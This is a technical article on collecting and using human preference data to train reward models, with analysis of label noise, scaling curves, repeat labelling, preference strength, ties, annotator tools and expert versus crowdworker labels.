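The simplest model to analyse gives each response a score that is a weighted sum of *d* features, such as its length or whether it answers the question. Training estimates the *d* weights from *n* comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao prove in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) that the error in the weights shrinks roughly in proportion to √(*d*/*n*). Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues had found the same rate in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) for the related problem of scoring *d* separate items, and proved that no method can beat it by more than a constant factor.

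Suppose a language model's final layer supplies *d* = 4,096 features. With *n* = 10,000 comparisons, √(*d*/*n*) is 0.64. Raising *n* to 80,000 lowers it to 0.23, but adding another 80,000 comparisons lowers it only to 0.16.

The result assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the features are fixed in advance, and that scores stay within a limited range. Most importantly, it assumes that the comparisons cover the differences that matter. If both answers to every medical question in the data are correct, adding more of these pairs won't teach the model how much people value correctness. In the version with separate items, a chain of comparisons has to link every item to every other. If workers compare A only with B, and C only with D, the developer can never tell from the data whether A is better than C. Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four possible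 responses where, however many comparisons the developer collects, the response with the highest estimated score is on average at least 0.1 worse than the best response.

A fine-tuned language model fits these assumptions only loosely. Training usually changes the features as well as the weights, as Zhu and colleagues acknowledge, so there is no fixed *d* to put into the formula. The model also starts with useful features from its earlier training on text, which helps a network with billions of parameters learn from tens of thousands of comparisons.

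The formula also implies much faster progress than the measured curves show. Pukdee and colleagues point out that a model orders two responses correctly whenever its error in the score gap is smaller than the true gap. Most mistakes are therefore on pairs with small gaps. If small gaps of every size are about equally common, halving the error roughly halves the number of mistakes. It also halves the average accuracy lost per mistake, because people are more evenly split on the pairs the model still gets wrong. The accuracy lost to estimation error is therefore proportional to the square of the error, and so to *d*/*n*, which means each doubling of the data should halve the distance to the ceiling. A model 8 points below its ceiling would be 4 points below after one doubling and 2 after the next. Bai and colleagues measured a gain of about one point per doubling.

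Theory can also predict progress that is far too slow. Sun and colleagues allow the score to be any sufficiently smooth function of the features. Apart from logarithmic terms, their error bound shrinks as *n* to the power −*s*/(*s* + *d*), where *n* is the amount of data, *d* is the number of features, and *s* depends mainly on how smooth the function is. If *s* is 2, doubling the data lowers the bound by only 0.03% with 4,096 features, but by 13% with eight. Theory can therefore fit almost any slope, depending on how many features matter, and nobody knows that number for a real preference model.

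### The cost of noisy labels

Random labelling errors make every pattern in the data fainter. Suppose the more popular response in a pair cites a source 55% of the time, when exactly one of the two does. If each label matches the popular choice with probability *a* = 0.72, the chosen response will cite the source only 52.2% of the time. The pattern's lead over an even split has shrunk to 2*a* − 1, or 0.44, of its original size. The number of labels needed to detect a small lead grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies the number by:

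1 / (2*a* − 1)²

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) derive the same factor for a method that trains a policy directly on comparisons, and explain how to extend their approach to preference models. The last column below converts the factor into lost accuracy, assuming each doubling of the data adds one point.

| Chance that a label matches the popular choice | Labels needed, compared with perfect labels | Accuracy lost at a given dataset size |
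|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 85% | 2.0 times | 1.0 point |
| 72% | 5.2 times | 2.4 points |
| 60% | 25 times | 4.6 points |

An agreement rate can't go straight into this formula, because two labellers who agree 72% of the time each match the popular choice more often than that. If every pair is equally noisy, the noise multiplies the number of labels needed by 1/(2*A* − 1), where *A* is the agreement rate. For a rate of 72%, that is 2.3. On this estimate, removing all the noise from a typical dataset would gain a little over one point, about as much as doubling the data. That gain is useful, but the noise doesn't explain why the next doubling adds so little.

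Chowdhury and colleagues tested heavy noise by reversing 40% of the labels on 10,000 comparisons of film reviews, in a task where the policy had to write positive reviews. By the formula, the 10,000 noisy labels were worth about 400 clean ones. A policy trained against an ordinary preference model earned an average reward of 0.78, compared with 0.99 when the labels were clean. Correcting the loss for the known error rate raised the reward to 0.94. The information in about 400 clean labels was therefore nearly enough for this task, but telling positive reviews from negative ones is much easier than judging an assistant's answers.

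Noise in the test labels also makes a model's progress look smaller than it is. If a model picks the popular response with probability *t*, its measured accuracy is (2*a* − 1)*t* + (1 − *a*), again assuming that all pairs are equally noisy. When a model improves by 1 point at picking the popular response, its measured accuracy rises by 0.7 points if *a* is 0.85 and by 0.44 points if *a* is 0.72. The measured gain of one point per doubling could therefore represent a real improvement of between 1.4 and 2.3 points. A developer could measure more of that improvement by testing against the majority choice of several labellers.

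### When the curve has to level off

Bai and colleagues' formula predicts that a network with 100 billion parameters will reach 80% accuracy at about 17 million comparisons. If disagreement between people limits accuracy to 80%, the gains from more data must fall below the formula's prediction before that point.

One curve that does so is a power law, in which each doubling closes the same fraction of the remaining gap. To match the formula's value and slope at 80,000 comparisons, it has to be:

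accuracy = 0.80 − 0.08 × (*D* / 80,000)^(−0.1875)

Each doubling then closes about 12% of the gap.

| Comparisons | Logarithmic formula | Power law with an 80% ceiling | Gain from the next doubling under the power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 68.5% | 67.7% | 1.5 points |
| 80,000 | 72.0% | 72.0% | 1.0 point |
| 800,000 | 75.5% | 74.8% | 0.6 points |
| 8,000,000 | 78.9% | 76.6% | 0.4 points |

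Bai and colleagues' data cover too narrow a range to tell these curves apart. Meta's continued gains at 1.4 million comparisons don't distinguish them either, because both curves are still rising there, by 1.0 point per doubling under the logarithmic formula and 0.6 under the power law. The 80% ceiling is an assumption, and a higher one would make the curves even harder to distinguish.

The two formulas give increasingly different estimates as the accuracy target rises. Reaching 75% would take about 590,000 comparisons under the logarithmic formula and 980,000 under the power law. For 78%, the estimates are 4.4 million and 130 million. A line fitted to tens of thousands of comparisons is therefore a poor basis for planning a collection of several million.

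### Common patterns and rare ones

Another explanation is that a model learns common patterns early, and further improvement depends on rare ones appearing in the data. For example, a dataset can contain thousands of comparisons showing that people prefer an answer that addresses the question, but very few showing which of two explanations of a particular tax rule is correct.

The overview *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) uses a simple model to show how much it can matter whether some situations are more common than others. In the model, a learner masters each kind of situation after meeting it once. If there are 1,000 equally common kinds, the chance that the next example is unfamiliar falls to 37% after 1,000 examples, 14% after 2,000 and 2% after 4,000. But if a few kinds are common and a great many are rare, the chance falls much more slowly, as a power law.

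In *Learning Curve Theory* (2021), Hutter links the slope of the learning curve to how often each kind of situation appears. If the frequency of the *k*th most common kind is proportional to 1/*k*^(1+α), the error falls with an exponent of α/(1 + α). An exponent of 0.1875, as in the power law above, requires an α of about 0.23. The tenth most common kind of situation would be about 17 times rarer than the most common one. That is plausible, since word frequencies in ordinary text follow a similar pattern.

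*Learning curves theory for hierarchically compositional data with power-law distributed features* (2025) suggests that neural networks can infer rare cases from common ones only to a limited extent. It analyses networks that learn artificial grammars in which some rules are much rarer than others. The networks could not infer the rare rules from the frequent ones, and in classification tasks their learning curve had the same exponent as in Hutter's model.

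This is probably the best explanation of the slow pace, because it predicts long, steady improvement without assuming that the labels are unusually bad. There is less evidence from preference models themselves. The training loss in *WorldPM* (2025) fell with the logarithm of the data, and its models seem to have learned to favour long answers first, but many mechanisms could produce such a curve. A developer could test the idea more directly by sorting held-out comparisons by how often similar ones appear in the training data, then checking whether late gains come mainly from the rare groups.

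### Level or slope?

A better protocol can reduce random noise, but this should mainly raise the accuracy curve without making it steeper. If cleaner labels are as informative as twice as many noisy ones, switching to them has the same effect as doubling the data once, at any dataset size, and the next doubling adds the same amount as before. Aouad and colleagues prove a similar result for the quality of responses selected with the help of a preference model. Bradley-Terry noise changes the constant in their guarantee, but the guaranteed gain still grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

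The best experimental evidence comes from machine translation. In *Data Scaling Laws in NMT*, Bansal, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained translation models on up to 512 million pairs of sentences. Filtering out poor translations lowered the error at a given dataset size but left the exponent at about 0.28. According to their fitted curves, the better of two filters helped as much as having about 1.8 times as much data. Adding random errors, such as deleted words and mismatched sentences, didn't change the exponent either, but it left the models with a higher error even at the largest dataset sizes, so extra data could not always make up for the noise.

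Systematic errors did more damage. When Bansal and colleagues replaced the human-written source sentences with machine translations, which repeat the same kinds of mistake, the exponent fell from about 0.28 to 0.19. In preference data, the equivalent would be workers who always favour the longer answer or never check facts, rather than workers who sometimes click the wrong button. Held-out comparisons from the same workers would not reveal the flatter curve, so a developer would need test labels from a more careful source to detect it.

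Better coverage can raise accuracy a great deal. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple scoring layer on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets, then tested all four models on general requests from UltraFeedback. The model trained on HH-RLHF was 74.0% accurate. The one trained on SHP, a set of comparisons from Reddit, reached 78.4%, although SHP's typical score gaps were smaller. By their measure, the SHP pairs covered the differences in the test set much better. If each doubling adds one point, gaining those 4.4 points would otherwise take about 20 times as much data. Coverage may not account for the whole lead, because the datasets differ in other ways and another preference model supplied the test labels. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own training data reached 82.2%, with less coverage than SHP but larger score gaps.

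Coverage could also change the slope. If a dataset leaves out a kind of request, more data from the same source may never teach the model to handle it. If such requests are present but rare, the developer could deliberately collect more of them. In the simple model of common and rare situations, making every kind equally frequent causes error to fall exponentially as data grows, rather than as a slower power law. Real developers can't balance their data this precisely, because they don't have a list of the distinctions their model has yet to learn.

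Raising the ceiling would also make the curve steeper. Suppose clearer instructions led people to agree more often, and the ceiling rose from 80% to 84%. If a model starts at 72% and each doubling still closes 12% of the gap, the next doubling would add about 1.4 points instead of 1.0. A developer could also get a steeper curve by removing the pairs people disagree on from the test set, but that wouldn't improve the model.

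## Is it better to label more pairs or to ask more about each pair?

A team that spends twice as much on each pair can afford only half as many pairs. If accuracy rises by one point each time the number of pairs doubles, having half as many lowers it by about one point, so the extra spending must add at least that much to be worthwhile. At that rate, multiplying the cost of a pair by *c* loses log₂ *c* points through having fewer pairs. This loss is about 1.6 points for three labels per pair and 2.0 for four, but only 0.14 for a follow-up question that adds 10% to the labelling time.

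*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, with each pair taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes, while *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) budgets $2 to $5. Only the relative cost of a repeat label and a label on a new pair matters for this decision, and the two cost about the same because a second labeller has to read the prompt and both responses from the beginning.

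### Three labels on one pair, or one label on each of three

Stiennon and colleagues found that, on pairs with enough labels to compare, a single labeller agreed with the researchers 72% of the time, and the majority choice of three labellers agreed 77% of the time. The team still usually collected one label per pair, to label as many pairs as possible.

The gain is smaller than a simple calculation would suggest. If three people each have an independent 72% chance of matching the researchers, at least two of them will match 81% of the time. Part of the shortfall comes from the researchers' own inconsistency. If every pair split 83–17, which is one way to get an agreement rate of 72%, a majority of three labellers would match a single researcher only 78% of the time. The rest is probably due to hard pairs, because when people are evenly split on a pair, a majority of three is no more likely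 than one labeller to match a researcher's choice.

Under the noise formula, a label's value for training is proportional to (2*a* − 1)², where *a* is the probability that the label is right. This gives 0.19 for a single label, which is right 72% of the time, and 0.29 for a majority label, which is right 77% of the time. Three single labels on different pairs are therefore worth 0.58, twice as much as one majority label. Errors by the researchers barely affect this ratio, because they reduce both labels' margins over chance by about the same proportion. Accuracy usually rises by one point each time the data doubles, so a model trained on the single labels should be about one point more accurate.

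Noisier labels would not reverse this result as long as the errors are independent. A majority vote of three labels on the same pair is worth at most 2.25 single labels when labels are barely better than guesses, and little more than one when they are nearly perfect.

Labelling more examples also worked better in experiments on other language tasks. *Clean or Annotate* (Chen, Yu and Bowman, 2021) compared 12,000 examples labelled once with 4,000 examples labelled three times, so both methods used 12,000 labels. Across four tasks and three models, the models trained on singly labelled examples did better every time. The table gives the average scores for two of the tasks.

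| Training data | Detecting offensive language | Judging whether one sentence follows from another |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 examples, majority of three labels | 80.4 | 56.9 |
| 12,000 examples, one label each | 81.5 | 58.7 |
| 10,000 examples, with the 1,000 most suspicious relabelled twice | 81.6 | 59.1 |
| 12,000 examples, best available labels (over budget) | 82.0 | 59.6 |

Even replacing every label with the best available one added less than a point. Chen, Yu and Bowman captured some of that gain more cheaply. They trained a model on 10,000 single labels, found the 1,000 examples it fitted worst, and collected the remaining 2,000 labels for those. However, a method that estimates how often workers confuse one answer with another did slightly better on these two tasks, at 81.8 and 59.2, without any relabelling.

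Sheng and colleagues explored relabelling in 2008. Their approach chooses examples by their predicted effect on the model, which requires retraining the model after each new label. Chen, Yu and Bowman estimate that retraining a large language model this way for 12,000 labels would take more than 30 years.

### A closer test with human preferences

Recent work on preference models rarely compares repeat labels with new pairs at the same cost, but Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) report enough results in *ResponseRank* to make the comparison. They used MultiPref, which has four human labels per pair, and trained an ordinary preference model on one randomly chosen label from each pair. They trained a second model on the same labels plus a measure of how far the four labellers agreed, so that it learned to give larger score gaps to pairs with more agreement.

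Training with the agreement measure on all the pairs raised the model's score on the RewardBench 2 benchmark from 52.6 to 55.6. With the measure, the model needed about 30% fewer pairs to match the ordinary model's final score. But each pair needed four labels rather than one, so matching that score took about 2.8 times as many labels.

The results on smaller samples allow a fairer comparison, because collecting four labels for each of a fifth of the pairs takes the same number of labels, about 6,300, as collecting one label for each of four fifths of the pairs.

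| Data used | Accuracy on held-out MultiPref pairs | RewardBench 2 score |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of pairs, four labels each | 74.5% | 37.7 |
| 80% of pairs, one label each | 74.5% | 48.8 |

The two methods tied on pairs from the same collection, but training on more pairs gave far better results on the benchmark. Some of that lead probably comes from longer training. The model with more pairs took well over twice as many training steps, even though it made two passes over its data and the other model made three. The tie also shows that the noise formula can undervalue repeat labels. On the MultiPref test, the ordinary model with two passes barely improved after the first fifth of the data, so additional pairs helped little there.

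*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) found a similar advantage for breadth in search engines. With a fixed number of AI labels marking relevant passages, labelling one passage for each of many queries ranked the right result higher than labelling up to four passages for each of fewer queries. Each query's labels were on different passages, so the result is better evidence about covering new queries than about cancelling labelling errors.

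*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) appears to recommend the opposite when human labels are scarce. It advises having people pick the best of a larger number of responses, *N*, to improve each training comparison. However, its analysis limits only the number of finished comparisons, not the work of picking the best response for each one. The paper estimates that this takes at most log₂ *N* pairwise judgments, or three for eight responses, but three is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament, and eliminating seven of the eight responses takes seven judgments. The advice may suit images, which people can take in at a glance, better than long answers, which they have to read.

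### When a second opinion is worth buying

Repeat labels make more sense when new pairs are expensive. With Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates, three labels per pair become the better purchase when producing a pair costs more than about three times as much as labelling it once. Ordinary chat responses cost far less than that to generate. A long research report, or a rare kind of request that a team has to find in its records, could cost more than that.

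Collecting several labels per pair also makes sense for test sets, because a developer pays for the labels once and uses them to judge every later model. If each label matches the choice most people would make 85% of the time, a majority of three matches it 94% of the time, so label noise hides less of a model's progress. But if the developer only wants to know which of two models is better, labelling three times as many test pairs once each would give more statistical power.

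Only repeat labels can show how much people disagree. A few labels on each of several hundred pairs are enough for a useful estimate of average disagreement, but measuring how people split on one pair takes far more labels on that pair. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculate that estimating a fairly close split to within 10 percentage points takes between 28 and 97 labels, depending on the split and the confidence required.

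A majority vote doesn't correct a bias that most workers share. If each worker has a 60% chance of choosing the longer of two equally good answers, a majority of three will choose it 65% of the time, so paying for more votes per pair makes the training data more biased.

### Should a team throw out the doubtful labels?

Stiennon and colleagues found that filtering their data generally made preference models less accurate. Labels that workers gave with low confidence were less useful than the others, but including them was still better than leaving them out. Removing the workers who agreed least with the researchers did not help either.

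This fits the noise formula, under which a label that is right 60% of the time is worth 0.04 and one that is right 80% of the time is worth 0.36. The weaker label is worth a ninth as much, but it still adds information, and the team has already paid for it. Filtering should help more when the doubtful labels are systematically wrong.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends collecting three labels per pair and discarding pairs with less than 70% agreement. A two-to-one vote is 67% agreement, so only unanimous pairs would be kept. If two labellers agree 72% of the time, 58% of pairs would be unanimous, and the team would pay for about five labels for each pair it keeps. The remaining labels would be very clean, but if all pairs are equally noisy, single labels on five different pairs would be worth more than twice as much as one kept pair.

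Lin and colleagues make a stronger case for filtering. They trained a preference model on all the data, removed the pairs with the smallest gaps between the model's scores for the two responses, and trained again. To check that small gaps indicate unreliable labels, they asked GPT-4 to judge 512 pairs from Bai and colleagues' data 12 times each. GPT-4 matched the human label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest gaps, and 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

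They argue on theoretical grounds that a single label represents people's preferences poorly when a pair is close. If 55% of people prefer one response, recording a win for it treats the split as 100–0. The error is much smaller for a pair that splits 95–5, so a dataset of clear pairs gives a training loss closer to the one that unlimited labels would give. But this compares the two losses on the same filtered pairs, so it doesn't account for what the model misses by never seeing the close ones, which could have taught it that some differences hardly matter.

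Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved both the trained assistants and the preference models' "calibrated accuracy". Calibrated accuracy is the accuracy predicted from a model's own score gaps, so it can rise because the model has become more confident, and training only on clear pairs would probably make it more confident. The improvement in the assistants is better evidence that filtering helps, although GPT-4 judged them too.

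In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) raised measured agreement through filtering alone. They collected three to five labels for most pairs, kept the three most similar labels for each pair, and removed pairs on which even those three differed widely. Weighted kappa rose from 0.489 to 0.843.

### Asking how much better

Asking labellers how strongly they prefer a response costs much less than hiring a second labeller. Labellers told Whitfill and Slocum that saying how much they would pay for the better response added roughly 6–10% to the time per pair. If accuracy rises by one point each time the number of pairs doubles, spending that extra time on more pairs would add about 0.1 points, so the strength question only has to add about that much to be worth asking.

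Developers have several ways to use the answer. Bai and colleagues used it only to drop the weakest preferences. Meta built it into the loss for Llama 2, by subtracting a margin *m* from the gap between the chosen and rejected scores:

loss = −ln σ(gap − *m*)

Here σ is the logistic function, and *m* is larger for stronger preferences. Wang and colleagues used margins of 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better", and proposed an alternative that multiplies the ordinary loss by *m*:

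loss = −*m* ln σ(gap)

The second version, which multiplies the loss by 3, is like including a strong preference three times in the dataset. When the gap between the two responses' scores has reached 3, an ordinary comparison widens it with a force of 0.05. Multiplying the loss by 3 raises this force to 0.14, while a margin of 3 raises it to 0.50, the same as if the scores were equal. Training with margins therefore stretches the score gaps, so a developer can no longer convert them directly into the probability that people will choose one response over the other.

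Wang and colleagues compared these losses by training models on the same 6,766 pairs. Workers had rated both responses in each pair from 1 to 5 on qualities such as helpfulness, chosen the better one, said how much better it was, and explained why in writing. All the models started from the same language model with 70 billion parameters.

| What the model learned from | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
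| Choices only | 91.5% |
| Choices, with strength as a margin | 91.5% |
| Choices, with strength as a multiplier | 92.7% |
| Helpfulness ratings only | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then choices | 92.7% |
| Ratings, then choices with strength as a margin | 93.0% |
| Ratings, then choices with strength as a multiplier | 93.7% |

Multiplying the loss by preference strength raised the score by about one point. Using strength as a margin without the ratings did not raise the overall score, because losses elsewhere, including 3.1 points on reasoning, offset a gain of 4.1 points on safety questions. The benchmark has 2,985 questions, which gives each score a standard error of around half a point, so the closest results could easily change order in another experiment.

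The success of the ratings is surprising, given the evidence that people compare more reliably than they grade. But these workers saw both responses while rating them, so each rating was partly a comparison. The choices also held information that the ratings missed, since workers consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the cases where both had the same helpfulness rating. In early experiments, inferring choices from which response was rated higher produced relatively poor preference models. This suggests that a team that wants to train on choices should ask for them directly.

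Other results for preference strength are weaker. In Kaufmann and colleagues' experiments, using workers' ratings of each preference as slight or clear raised the RewardBench 2 score by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. Qin, Feng and Yang (2024), in *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance*, used margins GPT-4 assigned, and accuracy on Bai and colleagues' human comparisons rose from 60.8% to 61.7%.

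Wang and colleagues saw a larger gain than Kaufmann and colleagues, possibly because the two teams measured strength of preference differently. Kaufmann and colleagues used one worker's answer per pair, while Wang and colleagues averaged three, so a pair counted as "much better" only if the workers broadly agreed. The useful information may therefore have been the agreement, which took three labels per pair, rather than the strength that each worker reported.

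Recording how long a worker takes to choose adds nothing to the cost of labelling, and people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. Using response times to gauge preference strength worked in Kaufmann and colleagues' simulations, but on MultiPref the times were no more useful than random numbers. The MultiPref times included time spent writing justifications and answering other questions, which probably hid any difference in decision time.

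Ordinary accuracy may also miss the main benefit of asking how strong each preference is. Whitfill and Slocum trained assistants directly on human comparisons, with and without the amounts people would pay. The two versions ranked the preferred response higher about equally often, at 51.6% and 51.1%. When each pair was weighted by its value, the version trained on the amounts scored 56.7% and the other 52.8%. The version trained on the amounts did better on pairs that differed in substance and worse on pairs that differed in style.

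### Ties and graded answers

Teams often discard ties, although a tie is good evidence that two scores should be close. Kaufmann and colleagues dropped ties from MultiPref, where they made up 26% of the labels, and suggest that future work could use them. Forcing workers to choose can still produce ties when their answers are averaged. Wang and colleagues gave workers no option to call two good responses equal, and then excluded the 22% of pairs whose average preference rounded to zero.

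A simple extension of the Bradley-Terry model can learn from ties. It assumes that people call a tie unless one response seems better by more than a threshold *t*:

P(A wins) = σ(gap − *t*)

P(B wins) = σ(−gap − *t*)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

With a threshold of 0.5, the model predicts a tie 24% of the time when two responses have equal scores. If A scores 2 points higher, it predicts a win for A 82% of the time, a tie 11% and a win for B 8%. If a labeller records a tie in that case, training pulls the two scores together.

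Adding more thresholds lets the same model handle graded answers such as "slightly better" and "much better". Meta's margin loss is closely related, since σ(gap − *m*) is the model's probability of an answer at least as strong as the one with threshold *m*. The margin loss is therefore weaker on mild preferences, because it keeps falling as the gap grows even when the worker said "slightly better". The full threshold model would penalise a very large gap in that case.

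### Asking for reasons

Labellers' written reasons could add information that their choices leave out, but training a model to write them has not clearly helped. Wang and colleagues trained models to compare two responses and name the better one. Those trained only to name the winner scored 90.0% on RewardBench, and those trained to write the labellers' justification first scored 88.1%. Most of the loss was on reasoning questions. Training on up to three labellers' justifications per pair worked better than training on one, which scored 86.1%.

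*PrivacyAlign* (Tamber, Puri and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons differently. It studies AI agents that write messages on a user's behalf and may reveal private details. The dataset has 1,350 pairs of messages and 3,516 annotations from 599 people. Each person marked whether each message leaked something sensitive or omitted something relevant, chose the better message, and explained why. Most training pairs had two or three annotations.

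Tamber and colleagues keep the annotators' views separate instead of combining them into one label. When the agent writes new messages for the same request, an AI judge reads the original pair and every annotation before comparing the new messages. Suppose one annotator notices that a message reveals a colleague's illness and another overlooks it. The judge can check whether the new messages also reveal the illness, but a single label would have recorded only a win, a loss or a tie.

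The AI judges were more reliable when given the annotations, and small agents trained with their scores followed people's privacy preferences more closely. In some tests this worked better than training a separate preference model on the annotations. The method needs human annotations for each training prompt, so it can't replace a preference model that must score requests nobody has annotated.

Tamber and colleagues compare two ways of using annotations they had already collected, so their comparison doesn't show whether collecting reasons was worth the extra annotation time. If writing a reason doubles the time spent on a pair, it has to improve accuracy about as much as doubling the number of pairs would. That is more likely for privacy, where annotators can point to a specific leak, than for a general preference between two acceptable answers. A team could test this by giving two groups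 of workers the same number of paid hours, asking only one group for reasons, and comparing the resulting models on the same held-out pairs.

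## How much do instructions, tools and the choice of workers matter?

In the most direct experiment on this question, giving annotators search engines and AI assistants improved a preference model much more than giving them written guidelines. Skywork AI researchers ran the experiment, reported in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, while assembling 40 million already labelled pairs from public sources. Annotators judged some of these pairs again, and the researchers used the new judgments to filter the data before training.

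The same annotators labelled three sets of pairs. For the first set, they saw only the conversation and the two responses. For the second, they also saw notes from language models on the type of task, how objective and how controversial the choice was, and what a user would want from a good response, along with a guideline for judging that pair. For the third, they could also use search engines and AI assistants. They had to search the web to check facts and have an AI run any code, but they could not leave the decision to the AI.

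| What annotators had | Average benchmark score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (Starting model, before the experiment) | 71.0 | |
| Conversation and two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| The same, plus notes and a guideline | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search engines and AI assistants | 74.2 | 3.2 |

The researchers first trained a preference model on each set to check that none was better to begin with. The scores were within 0.6 points of one another. The 0.4-point gain from the barest protocol is therefore too small to mean much, and the extra 0.7 points from the notes are barely larger than the difference the sets may have had at the start. The further 2.1 points from the tools are harder to attribute to such a difference, but they come from one round of labelling by one team of fewer than 20 annotators, some of whom also wrote the paper. In another of the team's experiments, human curation added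 2.3 points, compared with a total of 3.2 here.

The choice of benchmarks probably helped too, because several of them test whether a model can pick out the factually or mathematically correct answer, which is where checking facts should help most. The researchers also compared the labels produced by different methods with their own verified labels. People without AI tools matched 81% of the verified labels on objective questions and 76% on subjective ones. Combining people with language models raised these figures to 87% and 77%. The verified labels came from people who had used the tools, which favours the second method, but that advantage should apply to both kinds of question. Tools therefore seem to help little on subjective questions.

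Suppose, pessimistically, that the bare protocol always cost $0.10 per pair, the lowest price in the project, and the full one always cost $0.70, the highest. The same budget would then buy one-seventh as many pairs with the full protocol. If accuracy rises by one point per doubling of the data, having fewer pairs would lower it by 2.8 points, which equals the gap between the two protocols in the table. The full protocol would therefore break even, and it would pay off at any smaller price ratio, provided that a point on the benchmarks is worth about as much as a point of accuracy on held-out comparisons.

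To save time, the researchers also had language models mark some responses as correct or incorrect before annotators judged the pair. This could make annotators trust the models too much. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting labels suggested by an AI in a task with right answers. Participants tended slightly to report too few errors, and those who liked AI less were more accurate because they left fewer wrong labels uncorrected. If annotators all trust the same AI, they will share its mistakes, and collecting more labels won't average those mistakes out.

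### Errors that people don't notice

Labellers often don't check a model's answers unless the rules require it. Anthropic's crowdworkers missed dead links, probably invented by the model, that they could have caught with a single click.

A confident tone makes errors harder to notice. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told language models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously, and hid this instruction from the crowdworkers who judged the answers. The researchers then checked 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the answer was assertive. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. A separate group's ratings of overall quality correlated with assertiveness at 0.68, though this may be because good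 answers sound more assertive.

Carelessness doesn't explain these results well. In a related test, Hosking and colleagues included answers to the wrong prompt, and crowdworkers rated them lower than the proper answer more than 97% of the time. But the workers also marked these answers as less factual, although an answer about the wrong topic can still be true. Their poor overall impression of an answer seems to have affected how they judged its factuality. This is a problem for protocols that add separate questions about accuracy or harm, because those ratings may largely repeat the worker's general opinion.

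*Style Over Substance* (2023) found that crowdworkers judging accuracy barely separated correct short answers, which earned an Elo rating of 963, from short answers with several major factual errors, which earned 955. An 8-point lead means choosing the correct answer about 51% of the time. Experts were much better at finding the errors, though not perfect. But when judging helpfulness, they favoured longer answers more strongly than crowdworkers did. Hiring experts could therefore make accuracy labels more reliable but increase length bias in helpfulness labels, unless the longer answers really were more helpful.

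Both studies used models from 2023. Newer models make fewer obvious mistakes, but their remaining mistakes are probably harder to catch without looking something up.

The order of the responses seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found that annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. They suggest that the later response may make a stronger impression, or that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a multilingual evaluation, people judged a tenth of the comparisons again with the order reversed and gave the same verdict more than 90% of the time on average. Developers can also randomize the order, which turns any remaining order bias into noise but doesn't correct a preference for confident answers.

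### Experts, crowdworkers and pairs of annotators

MultiPref is the best public dataset for comparing experts with crowdworkers, because two experts and two crowdworkers judged every pair. The experts had a graduate degree in the relevant field (Kaufmann and colleagues). In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) looked at the 2,885 pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers also agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these pairs, counting ties as a label, and chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

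Chance could produce most of this apparently large effect of expertise. Suppose that on every pair 65% of people, experts or not, choose one response, 15% choose the other and 20% call a tie. Two people would then agree 48.5% of the time, close to the 49.9% that Jha found for two experts. On pairs where both groups were unanimous, the groups would still give different labels 23% of the time and choose opposite winners 8% of the time. Real pairs vary in difficulty, which would lower these disagreement rates somewhat, so part of the difference may be real.

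In MultiPref, two experts and two crowdworkers compared each pair of responses, so its data could show whether expertise affects which response people prefer. If expertise makes no difference, the two experts should choose the same response in a third of the pairs where the four people split two to two. A much higher share would show that experts and crowdworkers want different things.

Jha also ranked the six language models in the dataset by each group's choices, and the two rankings were identical. The groups therefore agree on the overall order of the models, at least when the models differ as much as these. This result doesn't show whether a preference model trained on experts' labels would be more accurate, and Jha only conjectures that the differences between the groups' choices matter for training.

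Experts would need to be much better than cheaper labellers to justify their price. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for preference models that handle images as well as text, researchers paid experts $250 an hour. Five minutes of an expert's time therefore costs about $21, which is 30 times the highest price per pair at Skywork. If accuracy rises one point each time the data doubles, better labels would have to add almost five points to make up for the smaller training set that experts could label for the same budget. Experts are better used on benchmarks, which need far fewer pairs. The researchers had three people judge each item and still found high agreement a significant challenge.

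Discussion is another way to get more reliable labels. In *EditScore*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked experts to rank edited images, either alone or in pairs who talked until they agreed on a ranking. The researchers measured how often individuals agreed with each other and how often pairs agreed with other pairs.

| What the experts judged | Agreement between individuals | Agreement between pairs |
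|---|---|---|
| Did the edit follow the instruction? | 90.3% | 93.3% |
| Did the edit leave the rest of the image alone? | 82.9% | 95.0% |
| Which image is best overall? | 79.1% | 90.3% |

The biggest improvement was in spotting unwanted changes to the rest of the image. Luo and colleagues think this is because one person easily overlooks small distortions that a second person points out. But agreement would probably rise even if the two people never spoke, because combining any two opinions cancels some individual errors. A third group, in which the researchers combined two people's separate rankings, would have shown how much the conversation added.

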